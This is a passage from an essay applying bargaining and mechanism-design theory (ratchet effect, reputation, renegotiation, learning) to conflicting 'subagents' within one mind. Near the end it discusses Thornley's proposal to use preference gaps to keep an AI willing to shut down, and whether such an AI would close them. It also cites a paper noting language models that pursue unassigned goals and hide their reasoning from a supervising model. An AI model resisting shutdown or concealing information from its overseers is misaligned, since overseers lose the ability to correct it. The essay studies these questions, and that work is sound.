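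Abreu and Gul proved that as stubborn types become equally rare on both sides, delay disappears unless both sides give in at exactly the same rate, though it may disappear slowly. If a stubborn work subagent would demand 55% instead of 60%, the music subagent has to give in immediately with some probability, because its demand is greedier and so harder to sustain. With a 1% chance of stubbornness on each side, they lose about 9% of the value to delay, and with a one-in-a-million chance they still lose about 3%.

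Delay also disappears if there are many stubborn types with different demands. The ordinary subagents then imitate types whose demands are almost compatible, and their shares are inversely proportional to their impatience. Two equally patient subagents would each get about half. So the 20% loss depends on both the symmetry and the assumption that a subagent can only imitate a type that demands 60%.

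In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran this game in the laboratory with stubborn types built in. Participants did imitate these types, although some opened with more accommodating demands.

### The ratchet effect

The subagents in the standoff were hiding their willingness to compromise. A party may also hide how much it has to gain, because the other side will ask for more once it knows. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in planned economies, where planners revised firms' incentives based on their past performance, so a factory that did well could expect a harder target. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that found workers holding down their output, and notes that companies often adjust sales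 quotas in the same way.

The evening hour shows why the problem is hard to solve. Suppose work has no use for the hour on the next three evenings but can set a price for it each evening. The hour is worth either 0.9 or 0.3 to music on all three, and only music knows which. Work can't promise tonight what it will charge tomorrow. If music's response tonight revealed a value of 0.9, work would charge 0.9 on both later evenings and music would gain nothing from them. If it revealed a value of 0.3, work would charge 0.3.

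A music subagent with the high value could therefore refuse tonight and gain 0.6 on each of the next two evenings. With δ = 0.9, that is worth 1.03 tonight, more than the 0.9 it could gain by getting tonight's hour for free. To get music to reveal its high value, work would have to give it the hour and pay it 0.13 as well. But a music subagent with the low value would also accept that offer, so work would learn nothing from the acceptance. The low-value subagent would gain 0.43 tonight and lose nothing by refusing to pay 0.9 on the later evenings, because it never expected to gain from them.

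Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved a stronger result for an employer and a worker who privately knows how able he is. The employer offers a new contract in the second period, after seeing the worker's first-period performance. When ability can take any value in a range, no first-period contract can get every type of worker to reveal his ability, even though there is only one later period. The ratchet effect therefore leads to a lot of pooling, where workers of different ability perform alike.

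When two workers differ only slightly in ability, the more able one loses almost nothing in the first period by imitating the less able one, and the employer will then underestimate his ability in the second. To prevent this, the employer has to pay more for the better performance. But the less able worker can then deliver that performance too, collect the extra pay and quit before the harder terms begin.

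### Recurring episodes of tough demands

Music can hide its value without causing any loss. If work charged 0.3 every evening, music would always buy, whatever its value. Losses begin when work tries to find out whether it could charge more, and if music's value changes over time, work will have to keep checking.

In *Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information*, Kennan (2001) studied a seller and a buyer who negotiate repeatedly. The buyer's value is either high or low and usually stays the same from one negotiation to the next. If the buyer accepts a tough demand, the seller learns that the value is high and makes another tough demand next time. If the buyer refuses, the seller thinks the value is probably low and makes a soft offer that any buyer would accept. After several soft offers, the seller sees enough of a chance that the value has become high to try a tough demand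 again.

In a simplified version, the hour is worth either 0.9 or 0.3 to music. Overnight, this value stays the same with probability 0.9; otherwise it is redrawn, with both values equally likely. Work thinks only about tonight's payment, and music buys the hour whenever it is worth at least the price. Work then does best to charge 0.9 if it thinks the chance of a high value is more than one third, and 0.3 otherwise.

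After a refusal, work knows that music's value was low. The chance of a high value is only 5% on the next evening, but it rises towards 50% as the refusal gets older. It passes one third on the eleventh evening, so work charges 0.3 for ten evenings and then tries 0.9 again. If music accepts, work keeps charging 0.9 until music's value falls and music refuses. On average, a refusal wastes an hour about once every 18 evenings. The cycle never ends because music accepts 0.3 whether its value is high or low, so work learns nothing at that price and its information goes out of date.

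Kennan's buyer and seller also look ahead. A buyer that accepts a tough demand can expect another one, so the seller has to make the tough price low enough to compensate. The seller also has to lower the soft price as the cycle goes on, because a low-value buyer could refuse a soft offer, make the seller pessimistic again and restart the cycle. If a high value is very persistent, even a high-value buyer will sometimes refuse a tough demand. A single refusal then doesn't convince the seller that the buyer's value is low, so the seller may try another tough demand straight away.

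*Informational Conflict and Business Cycles* (Kennan, 2001) describes many such pairs trading at once, with a publicly visible change that raises or lowers all the buyers' values together. Sellers risk less by making tough demands when values are low, because a lost trade is then worth less. Many sellers therefore make tough demands at the same time, and trade breaks down most often when times are already bad. For the two subagents, refusals would then be most common on evenings when the hour was worth relatively little to music.

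### How others use what they learn

Whether a reputation helps or hurts a subagent depends largely on whether others will later use what it reveals against it. A subagent known to return favours receives more of them, so it wants to be recognised. But if others know that it values the hour highly, it will have to give up more to get it, so it acts as if it values the hour less. Colluding firms faced a similar problem when their rivals could learn their costs.

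Concealing a trait is wasteful only when the behaviour that conceals it is wasteful. An ordinary subagent in the 1,000-evening game hides that it is ordinary, because music would stop cooperating if it knew, but it does this by doing favours, which make both better off. In contrast, a subagent that hides its willingness to compromise leaves Saturdays unused, and one that hides a high value may have to refuse an hour it wants.

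Work could remove the ratchet effect by binding itself to future terms, as some of the earlier mechanisms assume. If it fixed one price for all three evenings in advance, music would buy whenever the hour was worth more than that price and would have no reason to pretend. Forgetting music's past purchases would protect music too, but if work and music forgot everything, they would lose the record of who had returned favours. They can keep that record safely if they limit how they use the rest of the history. Escobar and Toikka's test, for example, stores all claims but uses them only to check that the pattern is plausible, so an honest claim to a high value tonight doesn't raise the price of tomorrow's hour.

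## Whether long-lived parties would find the efficient arrangement

Most of the theorems so far prove that an efficient or nearly efficient arrangement exists. To end up with it, the parties must also identify it, agree on how to divide its gains, and keep to it even when both would later like to change it. Skrzypacz and Toikka's inequality, for example, determines whether an efficient mechanism is possible, but two parties that satisfy it might never adopt one.

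### Refusing forever is also an equilibrium

Suppose work and music use the split-the-difference rule every evening. If work always names 1 and music always names 0, they never trade. Music could get the hour only by paying at least what the hour is worth to it, and work could sell the hour only for nothing, so neither gains by changing its number. Never trading is therefore an equilibrium, however patient the subagents are.

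Athey and Miller note that permanent refusal also gives each trader its lowest equilibrium payoff, which makes it the strongest threat against a party that breaks an agreement. But two subagents could refuse to trade from the start and never stop, and Escobar and Toikka's theorem doesn't rule this out.

### Identifying a good rule

The subagents need to know how their values are distributed to choose the right balanced payment. Athey and Miller point out that traders who don't share knowledge of the distribution may find it hard to agree on which equilibrium is best.

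A fixed price gives the subagents no reason to misreport their values, whatever the distribution, but a badly chosen price can lose much of the possible gain. Suppose they choose 1/2 because they think music's values range from 0 to 1, when those values actually range from 0 to 0.6. They get 42% of the possible gains, while a price of 0.3 would give them 75%. They could adjust the price by watching how often music buys, but music would then have a reason to refuse some hours it wants in order to lower the price.

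There may also be no best arrangement to find. Many theorems guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to efficiency, but not efficiency itself. Legros (1989) describes two partners in this position, who can always improve a contract by reducing its remaining inefficiency, ε. If they lose nothing by negotiating, they never sign. If they lose by delaying and a smaller ε takes longer to state, they settle for a contract that falls short of efficiency.

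### Dividing the gains

Once the subagents know which rules are efficient, they still have to choose between rules that favour different sides. In the balanced scheme with fresh uniform values, music's flat payment of 0.25 to work splits the gains equally, but the hour would be used just as efficiently with other amounts.

If cooperation ends for good after any refusal, the scheme is self-enforcing at δ = 0.9 for any flat payment between 0.25 and 0.30. Across this range, work's share of the gains varies from 50% to 80%. At δ = 0.95, the payment can range from about 0.21 to 0.32, and work's share from 25% to 90%. More patient subagents therefore have a wider range of possible splits to disagree about.

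Either might even prefer an inefficient rule. At a fixed price of 1/2, each gains 1/16 per evening. If work got a quarter of the gains from the efficient scheme, it would receive only 1/24, so it would rather keep the fixed price. If each feigns stubbornness to get better terms, the resulting delay can use up part of the gains they are trying to divide.

### Proposing a rule under private information

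A subagent that proposes a rule usually knows something about its own type, and its choice of proposal may reveal what it knows. Economists call this the *informed-principal problem*, where the principal is the party making the proposal.

Suppose the hour is worth 0.9 credits to music on evenings when music can use it. A keen music subagent can use it on nine evenings in ten and a lukewarm one on only three, and work doesn't know which it faces. Music can offer 0.4 credits every evening for a permanent right to the hour, or 0.5 for each hour it uses. A keen subagent would gain an average of 0.41 credits per evening from the permanent right and 0.36 from paying by the hour. A lukewarm one would lose 0.13 with the permanent right and gain 0.12 by paying by the hour. Only a keen subagent would therefore offer to buy the permanent right. Work would infer from that offer that music is keen and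 demand a higher price, so a keen subagent may offer to pay by the hour instead.

In some settings, this problem has no effect on the result. Mylovanov and Tröger (2014), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, showed that when parties can pay each other and their types are independent and affect only their own payoffs, a proposer of any type can achieve the allocation it would have chosen before learning its type. If the proposer is one of two traders, it can do this with a participation fee, an option to buy the other out, and resale at posted prices. Without payments that both sides value equally, a proposer that knows its type will generally not choose the mechanism it would have chosen beforehand.

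But the allocation that is best for the proposer may not be efficient. Work's best take-it-or-leave-it price, for example, yields only 75% of the possible gains when values are uniformly distributed.

The two subagents can do better by settling the rules before they learn the values the rules will apply to. If values are new every evening, neither subagent knows anything about tomorrow's values that the other doesn't. A proposer with all the bargaining power would then want to maximize the total gains from tomorrow onwards, because it could take them as a fixed fee. This argument is in the spirit of Coase's claim that parties free to bargain will reach an efficient outcome. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) examines it and studies how the timing of commitment limits what contracts can achieve. Early agreement helps less when values persist, because each subagent already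 knows something about its own future values when they negotiate.

A wider choice of offers can also make bargaining more predictable. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2022) lets the parties propose any procedure for allocating one good, such as a menu of outcomes from which the other side chooses. When only one side has private information, the model has a single equilibrium outcome.

Pęski (2024), in *Bargaining with Mechanisms and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, extended this to two parties that each have two possible types. In each round, a randomly chosen party makes an offer. Bargaining ends when the other party accepts, and both must then carry out the agreement. Pęski proved that each party gets at least its chance of being the proposer multiplied by what it would earn if it owned the good and could name one price.

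Suppose nobody owns tonight's hour, each of two subagents values it at 10 or 1 credits with equal odds, and each is equally likely to propose. A subagent that owned the hour and valued it at 1 would ask for 10, sell half of the time and otherwise keep it, for an average of 5.5. One that valued it at 10 would get 10. Since each subagent proposes half of the time, its guaranteed payoff is half of these amounts, 2.75 or 5, which average 3.875. Efficient use of the hour yields an average total of 7.75, exactly enough to cover both guarantees, so the subagents must reach an efficient agreement.

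In other cases, the guarantees don't use up all the gains. Pęski found that the remainder is never more than 6.25% of the highest possible value, and that when the parties are very patient, it goes to the one whose lower possible value is smaller. An earlier draft, *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2024), adds that the outcome can still give the good to the party that values it less. The full result depends on the parties being unable to reopen a deal they have accepted, and nobody has extended it to parties with more than two types each.

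One party's private information can also bear on both parties' payoffs. Work might know that the person will be too tired to play well tonight, so a low price proposed by work would suggest to music that the hour is worth less to it. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) studied single trades in which a proposed price can reveal what the proposer knows. They found broad conditions under which every equilibrium in the class they consider achieves at least a constant fraction of the full gains from trade. The guaranteed fraction depends heavily on rare cases in which the seller has very pessimistic information or the buyer has very optimistic information.

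### Rules that survive a vote

A rule chosen in advance must also survive once the parties know their types. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, call a rule *incentive-efficient* if no other rule under which parties report honestly would make some party better off without making another worse off. When they apply this test after the parties learn their types, they count every type a party might have had. But in a vote, each party knows its own type and may learn about the others from how they vote. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone would reject an incentive-efficient rule.

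They therefore called a rule *durable* if, for any proposed alternative, the vote has an equilibrium in which the parties are certain to keep the existing rule. They proved that some rules are both efficient and durable, but durability alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

Legros discusses their example, which applies easily to the two subagents. Each subagent is equally likely to be in either of two moods and knows only its own. Their usual routine is worth 2 to each. A joint project is worth 3 to each if their moods match and nothing if they differ. If they reported their moods honestly and chose the project only when the reports matched, each would average 2.5.

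The routine is durable anyway. Suppose each subagent expects the other to vote against the change, and to report a random mood if the change passes. The reports would then match half the time, whatever the true moods were, and each subagent would average only 1.75. Both therefore vote for the routine.

Holmstrom and Myerson argued that nobody can force parties that act separately to communicate effectively. Legros accepted this but considered it a weak defence of the definition, since parties that chose a rule before learning their types would hardly choose one that is worse for every type. He proposed a stricter test, strong durability, under which no equilibrium of the vote may leave any type of any party better off than the existing rule does. In both versions an outsider proposes the alternative, and if the parties make their own proposals, the informed-principal problem returns.

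### Reopening the deal

Two subagents can both accept a rule and still both want to change its outcome. In the split-the-difference example with v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the offers are about 0.48 and 0.52, so work keeps the hour. But each subagent can then infer the other's value from its offer, and both would gain from a deal at 0.50.

But if they always made such deals, their first offers would change. Suppose v is really 0.8. Music's usual offer would get it the hour for about 0.57. If it instead offered 0.48, work would think v was 0.6 and agree to the second deal at 0.50. Music would save about 0.07 by understating its value. Work would have a similar reason to exaggerate, so neither could trust the other's first offer.

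*Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) shows that this conflict also arises when parties divide several goods. In one example, two people share food and athletic supplies, and only one of them knows how much he wants each. To keep his report honest, the best agreement usually has to require, after some honest reports, a division that both people would like to change. The possible waste deters him from making the same report when his preferences are different. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the parties can get the largest expected gains only if they bind themselves not to renegotiate.

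Renegotiation can also weaken punishments for breaking an agreement, just as, in Garrett's analysis, it weakened the threat to exclude a party that refuses to join. Athey and Miller acknowledge that their threat of permanent refusal amounts to assuming that the traders can commit not to renegotiate, and they leave open what would happen if the traders could not.

The threat is more credible if the punishment benefits the injured party. In the balanced scheme with δ = 0.9 and equal gains, the relationship is worth 0.83 credits to each subagent at the start of an evening. If work breached, the two could require it to pay music a fine of 0.83 credits before trade resumed and before either learned that evening's value. Work would then be no better off than if music never traded with it again. But music would receive the fine and they would go on trading efficiently, so music would have no reason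 to waive the punishment. Work might still delay payment in the hope of a smaller fine.

### What learners come to do

Instead of negotiating a rule, the subagents might learn from experience how to respond to each other. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the best reply to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs give some probability to everything that can happen under the actual strategies, the players eventually predict play almost perfectly, and their behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player needs to know its own payoffs but not the others'.

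That equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose the two subagents can again exchange favours that cost the giver 0.5 and bring the other 1.5, now with no fixed last evening. Each thinks the other will either always refuse or help until someone refuses. If p is the probability of the second strategy, helping is the better choice when

p ≥ 0.5(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, the cutoff is about 5.6%. If both subagents start at 3%, each refuses on the first evening, takes the other's refusal as confirmation, and never helps. Their beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, and they predict each other correctly, but they never learn what would have happened if they had helped at the start.

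The condition on beliefs is also hard to justify in general. Nachbar (1996) showed that prediction and optimisation can conflict. If each player considers a wide range of strategies for the other, its own best reply may fall outside the range that the other considers. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) proves the stronger result that, in some very simple games where players lack information about each other, they almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium. A fixed price avoids this difficulty, because each subagent can choose well without predicting the other.

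Many simpler learning methods don't use beliefs. They try to minimise *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best single action, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. Over T evenings, the average regret is

max over a of (1/T) Σ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ is what the player did, bₜ is what the other player did and u is the player's payoff. A method succeeds by this standard if average regret falls to zero or below over time.

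In the game of favours, a subagent would have been 0.5 better off refusing on each evening it helped, if the other subagent's moves had stayed the same. Its average regret is therefore half the share of evenings on which it helped, so to eliminate regret it must almost stop helping, even if it is very patient. This calculation ignores the favours it would lose if the other subagent responded to its refusals.

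The problem remains when values are private. If work always names 1 and music always names 0, neither regrets its number, whatever its value that evening, so they could go forever without trading. With a fixed price of 1/2, subagents that measure regret separately for each value learn to trade whenever the price suits them, and so approach the 75% that a fixed price can achieve. The result here depends more on the rule under which they learn than on their patience.

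### Evidence from experiments and simulations

Experiments can test whether people find efficient equilibria in games where they exist in theory. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued, so the probability of continuing served as δ. For comparison, other participants played games of fixed length. Dal Bó found that the chance of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and that behavior closely matched the theoretical predictions.

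In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had participants play many repeated games to see how experience changed their behaviour. In each round, both players earned 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version of the game. After each round, the game continued with probability 1/2 or 3/4.

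These payoffs determine how patient players must be for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. A stricter test is whether a player should cooperate when there is an even chance that the other will always defect.

| Points for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium | Lowest δ for cooperation to pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
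| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Cooperation was therefore possible in equilibrium in five of the six versions of the game, and it passed the stricter test in three. In the one version where it was not an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as players gained experience. In the other five, it sometimes failed to become common, even when it passed the stricter test.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many experiments of this kind. They found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium, but that this alone doesn't lead most of them to cooperate. Cooperation becomes common only when it is attractive even to players who are quite unsure what the other player will do.

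Participants in these games know both players' payoffs, so they don't have to discover how much a favour is worth to the other side. The results show that coordination can fail even without private information, but they don't measure how much harder coordination would be for two subagents with hidden values.

Pricing simulations show that some learning programs can find profitable arrangements without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run payoff of each price it could set, given the recent prices, so it can learn that undercutting today leads to lower profits later. With two sellers and δ = 0.95, the programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring over ordinary competition. If one undercut the other,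 prices fell for a while and then gradually recovered.

However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this behaviour, and they did worse in larger groups. In the main experiment, their share of the extra profit fell from about 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. The sellers' costs stayed fixed, so the programs never had to deal with private information that changed from one period to the next.

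In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that prices can stay above competitive levels without such retaliation. Both sellers can end up charging high prices if one uses a regret-minimising method and the other chooses a pricing policy that earns a good profit against it, even if the second seller ignores what the first one does. This model also has no hidden costs.

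## Whether the parts of one mind meet these conditions

If the parts of a mind could always reach an efficient bargain, a mind with several goals might act as though it had only one. Writers on agency disagree about whether it would, and they have mostly not considered what the parts might hide from each other.

### A contract to give up vetoes

The committee in *Why Subagents?* makes a change only when every member agrees. Wentworth argued there that an agent choosing from a finite set of options, with preferences that never run in a circle, makes the same choices as some committee of this kind. But a mind could make those choices without containing any such members, so the argument can't show that its parts have memories, plans or secrets.

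Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of such a committee would gain by changing how it works. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

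John and David start with cheese and receive three random offers to swap their pizza for another, which they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, John could give up the first veto in return for David giving up the second. But if one kind of offer is more common than the other, this deal could hurt one of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery, held when John and David sign the contract, that decides whether each loses his veto. They set the odds so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which suits both of them.

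Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. Then the right probabilities of giving up the veto are 1 for John and 2/3 for David.

| Final pizza | Veto rule | Both vetoes dropped | Contract with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

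Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of those two. The group will therefore keep signing such contracts until a single utility function describes what it does, unless there is "some kind of bargaining breakdown".

The pizza example contains something to bargain over. With John's veto gone, both friends gain as long as David gives up his own with a probability above 5/12. John wants that probability to be 1, and David wants it as low as possible. Both know all the numbers in the table, so neither can mislead the other. If John alone knew how much he disliked anchovy, he could claim that it was worth 0 to him instead of 1, and that he needed a probability above 1/2 to break even. One reader cited Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem against the post for this reason.

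The theorem doesn't rule out every such contract. The lottery with odds of 2/3 depends only on how often each offer comes and on both friends preferring pepperoni to mushroom, so it would work even if each kept the strength of his tastes secret. Like a fixed price, it can't be manipulated by lies, but it also can't adjust to how much anyone cares.

### Thornley's objection

The argument matters to AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it willing to shut down on command. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such a system would have a reason to close the gaps.

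Thornley replied that the friends lose out because of the veto rule, and that missing preferences alone do no harm. Under an alternative he calls the Caprice Rule, an agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. If the friends hold mushroom and know that offers of anchovy and then pepperoni are coming, they will accept both. A short-sighted agent couldn't follow this rule, but it also wouldn't notice that it had missed the pepperoni, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

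Wentworth answered that an agent can care about the future and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by having the agent compare gambles. Suppose the friends hold mushroom and can switch to anchovy, with a 40% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, which they would accept. The switch is worth 2.6 on average to David, who values mushroom at 1, and 1.8 to John, who values mushroom at 2. They disagree, so the rule allows either choice. If the chance of the pepperoni offer were above 50%, both would gain from switching and the rule would require it.

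*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position. Its theorems about agents with incomplete preferences hold regardless of how long or complicated the series of choices is. Thornley concedes, though, that an agent following his rule may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

Both sides take the members' utilities as known. When the future is uncertain, applying the Caprice Rule requires knowing how strongly each member feels. The 50% cutoff comes from John's values, and it would be 67% if anchovy were worth 0 to him. A committee that had to ask John for his values would face the same problem of honest reporting as work and music do with their evening hour. This last claim, like much of what follows, is an inference from the economics. The theorems about repeated trade were proved for firms and traders, so applying them to a mind requires checking each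 of their assumptions.

### Lasting and patient parts

A subagent can be rewarded or charged later only if it will still exist and care about what happens then. Wentworth and Lorell note a tension in their own argument, because their subagents judge each trade by its immediate result but sign contracts entirely for the sake of later results. They suggest that this could make sense if something like a designer or evolution had arranged the preferences in advance. Otherwise, the subagents would also have to look ahead when they trade.

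The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that people discount the future in a way that sets a person's present interests against later ones. In his account, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth about

A/(1 + kD)

today, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, staying up to play music is worth 6 tonight, and going to sleep is worth 10 tomorrow. Sleep then counts for only 5 tonight, so music wins. A month in advance, the same person would have chosen sleep.

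Ainslie's remedy is to treat tonight's choice as a precedent for later nights. If tonight's choice also determines the next four nights, music is worth 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 13.7 and sleep is worth 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.5, so the person prefers sleep without any change in k. Ainslie compares this to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one defection makes later ones more likely.

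Discounting of this kind may leave a subagent more patient than it seems. With k = 1, tomorrow counts half as much as today, which would suggest a discount factor of only 0.5. But the next 100 evenings together count as much as 4.2 evenings like tonight, and a constant discount factor would have to be about 0.81 to give an endless series of future evenings the same value. The threat of losing all later cooperation could therefore deter a subagent that seems to care little about tomorrow. However, its preferences will reverse as an evening approaches, and the theorems for a constant δ don't allow for that.

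Subagents also come and go. A subagent with a discount factor of 0.98 and a 5% chance of disappearing each evening has an effective discount factor of about 0.93. An interest that first appears this year is in the position of Garrett's late joiners, since it lost nothing by not having paid earlier. A mind may also reorganise its parts, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Coalitional agency* (2024) that subagents will find it hard to trust a reorganisation imposed from above to serve their interests.

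### What one part can hide from another

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), by the economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, presents a model based on evidence that brain systems differ in how far they look ahead and in what information they can access. In the model, one system cares only about the present and knows how much consumption is worth today. The other, which sets the rules, also cares about the future but can't observe that value.

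If the far-sighted system asked, the short-sighted one would always say that today's consumption was extremely valuable. The best rule Brocas and Carrillo found lets the person consume more today only if they also work more today. Since the short-sighted system dislikes working, it will ask to consume more only when it wants to enough to work for it. In a variant where the short-sighted system is biased towards some pleasure, the best rule sets a limit and allows any amount below it.

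Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo modelled a different conflict in *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (2014). Several brain systems perform tasks at the same time and share limited resources. Two of them privately know how much their task needs, and a coordinator divides the supply. The best rule caps what each of the two can get, and lowers the cap as the other asks for more. A system with modest needs gets everything it asks for, so performance can be flawless on simple tasks.

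A cap can keep claims honest because, in this model, a system has no use for more than it needs. Suppose the same were true of the work and music subagents, and that tonight music needs 20 minutes of the evening hour and work needs 50. Each can have up to 30 minutes, or more if the other leaves it unused. Music asks for 20 and gets it, and work gets the remaining 40. Neither could do better by lying, and no payments are needed. But the rule doesn't account for how far each falls short. If music needed 40 minutes and work 50, each would get 30, although work would be 20 short and music only 10. The rule would also no longer keep claims honest if each subagent always wanted more time, as in most of the earlier examples.

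Both models are theoretical, and neither shows that a brain system misreports what it knows. In both, one party sets the rules and the others must accept them, whereas Wentworth's committee members can refuse. A part may also be too simple to lie. In Ngo's frame, goals act like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves, though he accepts that this becomes less plausible for smaller and lower-level parts. A reflex that always reports its state truthfully needs no reward for honesty, so private information would not be an obstacle to efficient cooperation among such parts.

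Hidden information is easier to demonstrate in systems built from several language models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervising model that hands out subtasks and combines the results. Each subordinate model has read things the supervisor hasn't, has parameters that nobody can easily interpret, and may reveal only some of its reasoning. The researchers argue that this hidden information does no harm while the models share a goal, but they cite experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had assigned them. Their remedies come from mechanism design, and their formal definition of a mechanism includes a payment to each agent. Such payments would work only if the models valued something the supervisor could give or withhold. Their position paper is about artificial systems, so it offers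 little evidence about brains.

### Passing needs and lasting strengths

Repeated schemes work well for short-lived needs. Under Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition, two subagents with payments and equal ranges of values need a discount factor of only 0.5 if hunger or fatigue is new every evening. For an ambition that lasts six months on average, they would need about 0.994.

Many goals also differ from needs because their strength lasts. A person may care about music for life, and only the music subagent may know how much. The strength of this goal is then a type that never changes, even if the subagent's needs vary from evening to evening. With payments, this is Skrzypacz and Toikka's case of private long-run averages, in which even unlimited patience may not be enough.

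Without payments, the strength of a goal may be impossible to discover, as with the unchanging value in the comparison with firms. Suppose the hour is worth 10 or 1 to a mild music subagent, depending on the evening, and 30 or 3 to a passionate one. The passionate subagent values everything three times as much, so it ranks every schedule of hours as the mild one does. A rationing rule can reveal which evenings are urgent for the music subagent, but no rule that hands out only hours can reveal whether that subagent is mild or passionate.

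Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the two subagents' values share a common scale. If they don't, tripling one subagent's values doesn't affect Pareto efficiency, and the rationing rule loses nothing. If they do, an ordinary evening is worth 3 to the passionate music subagent and 1 to the work subagent, so splitting such evenings equally wastes part of the possible total value.

### Refusal and exclusion

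Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each party can refuse to take part. If a mind can overrule its parts, the theorem no longer applies, and the scheme of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet could achieve efficiency even for a single evening, provided the parts had a common currency. Efficiency would therefore be easier to reach if the parts could not refuse, although some of them might do worse than under the old habit.

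Real minds probably lie between these cases. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggested that a decision may need consent only from the subagents strong enough to block it. A veto can also date from earlier in life. Ngo suggests that a goal may keep its influence because it gained that influence early, as his own childhood goals still affect what he does. In economic terms, such a goal owns a share of the hour, and Loertscher and Marx's results suggest that an efficient bargain becomes much harder if that share is the whole hour.

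Refusing must also leave a party worse off. Skrzypacz and Toikka's entry fees depend on the threat of excluding a party forever if it doesn't pay, and it is hard to see how a mind could carry out that threat against its own need for sleep. It could ignore the need for a night or two, but the rest of the mind would suffer and soon want to end the exclusion. Garrett's point about renegotiation applies here. The threat of going back to the old habit is more believable but weaker.

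### Promises without a court

Wentworth and Lorell's subagents sign contracts, commit themselves in advance or modify themselves. No court enforces deals between the parts of one mind, though people sometimes get outside help with keeping a commitment, for instance by giving a friend money to keep if they break a resolution.

Ngo considers what could make such agreements binding. If an earlier self was badly mistaken, keeping its promises will require large sacrifices. It may also have been too unsophisticated to predict whether later selves would keep its promises, so it couldn't have made them conditional on an accurate forecast. Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust. A person who breaks their past self's promises has less reason to expect their future self to keep the ones they make now. Many agents might therefore naturally settle on keeping promises. Ngo also thinks that doing so often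 requires little sacrifice, because later selves tend to have more resources. He calls these ideas speculative. Some of the researchers he mentors have since studied the relationship between past, present and future selves as a game in which their interests partly align and partly conflict.

The theory of repeated games supports part of this answer. If each self expects one broken promise to end all trust, it will keep any promise when it values future trust more than what it would gain by breaking that promise. But never trusting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't imply that self-trust will develop.

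In most of the earlier schemes, both parties can see who claimed what and who received the hour. In a mind, memory keeps those records, and a subagent that can influence what the person remembers may be able to reduce what it appears to owe. For example, a music subagent that has had six of the last ten evenings would benefit if the person recalled only four. The theorems about quotas and tokens don't cover records that one party can edit.

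### Agreeing on a procedure

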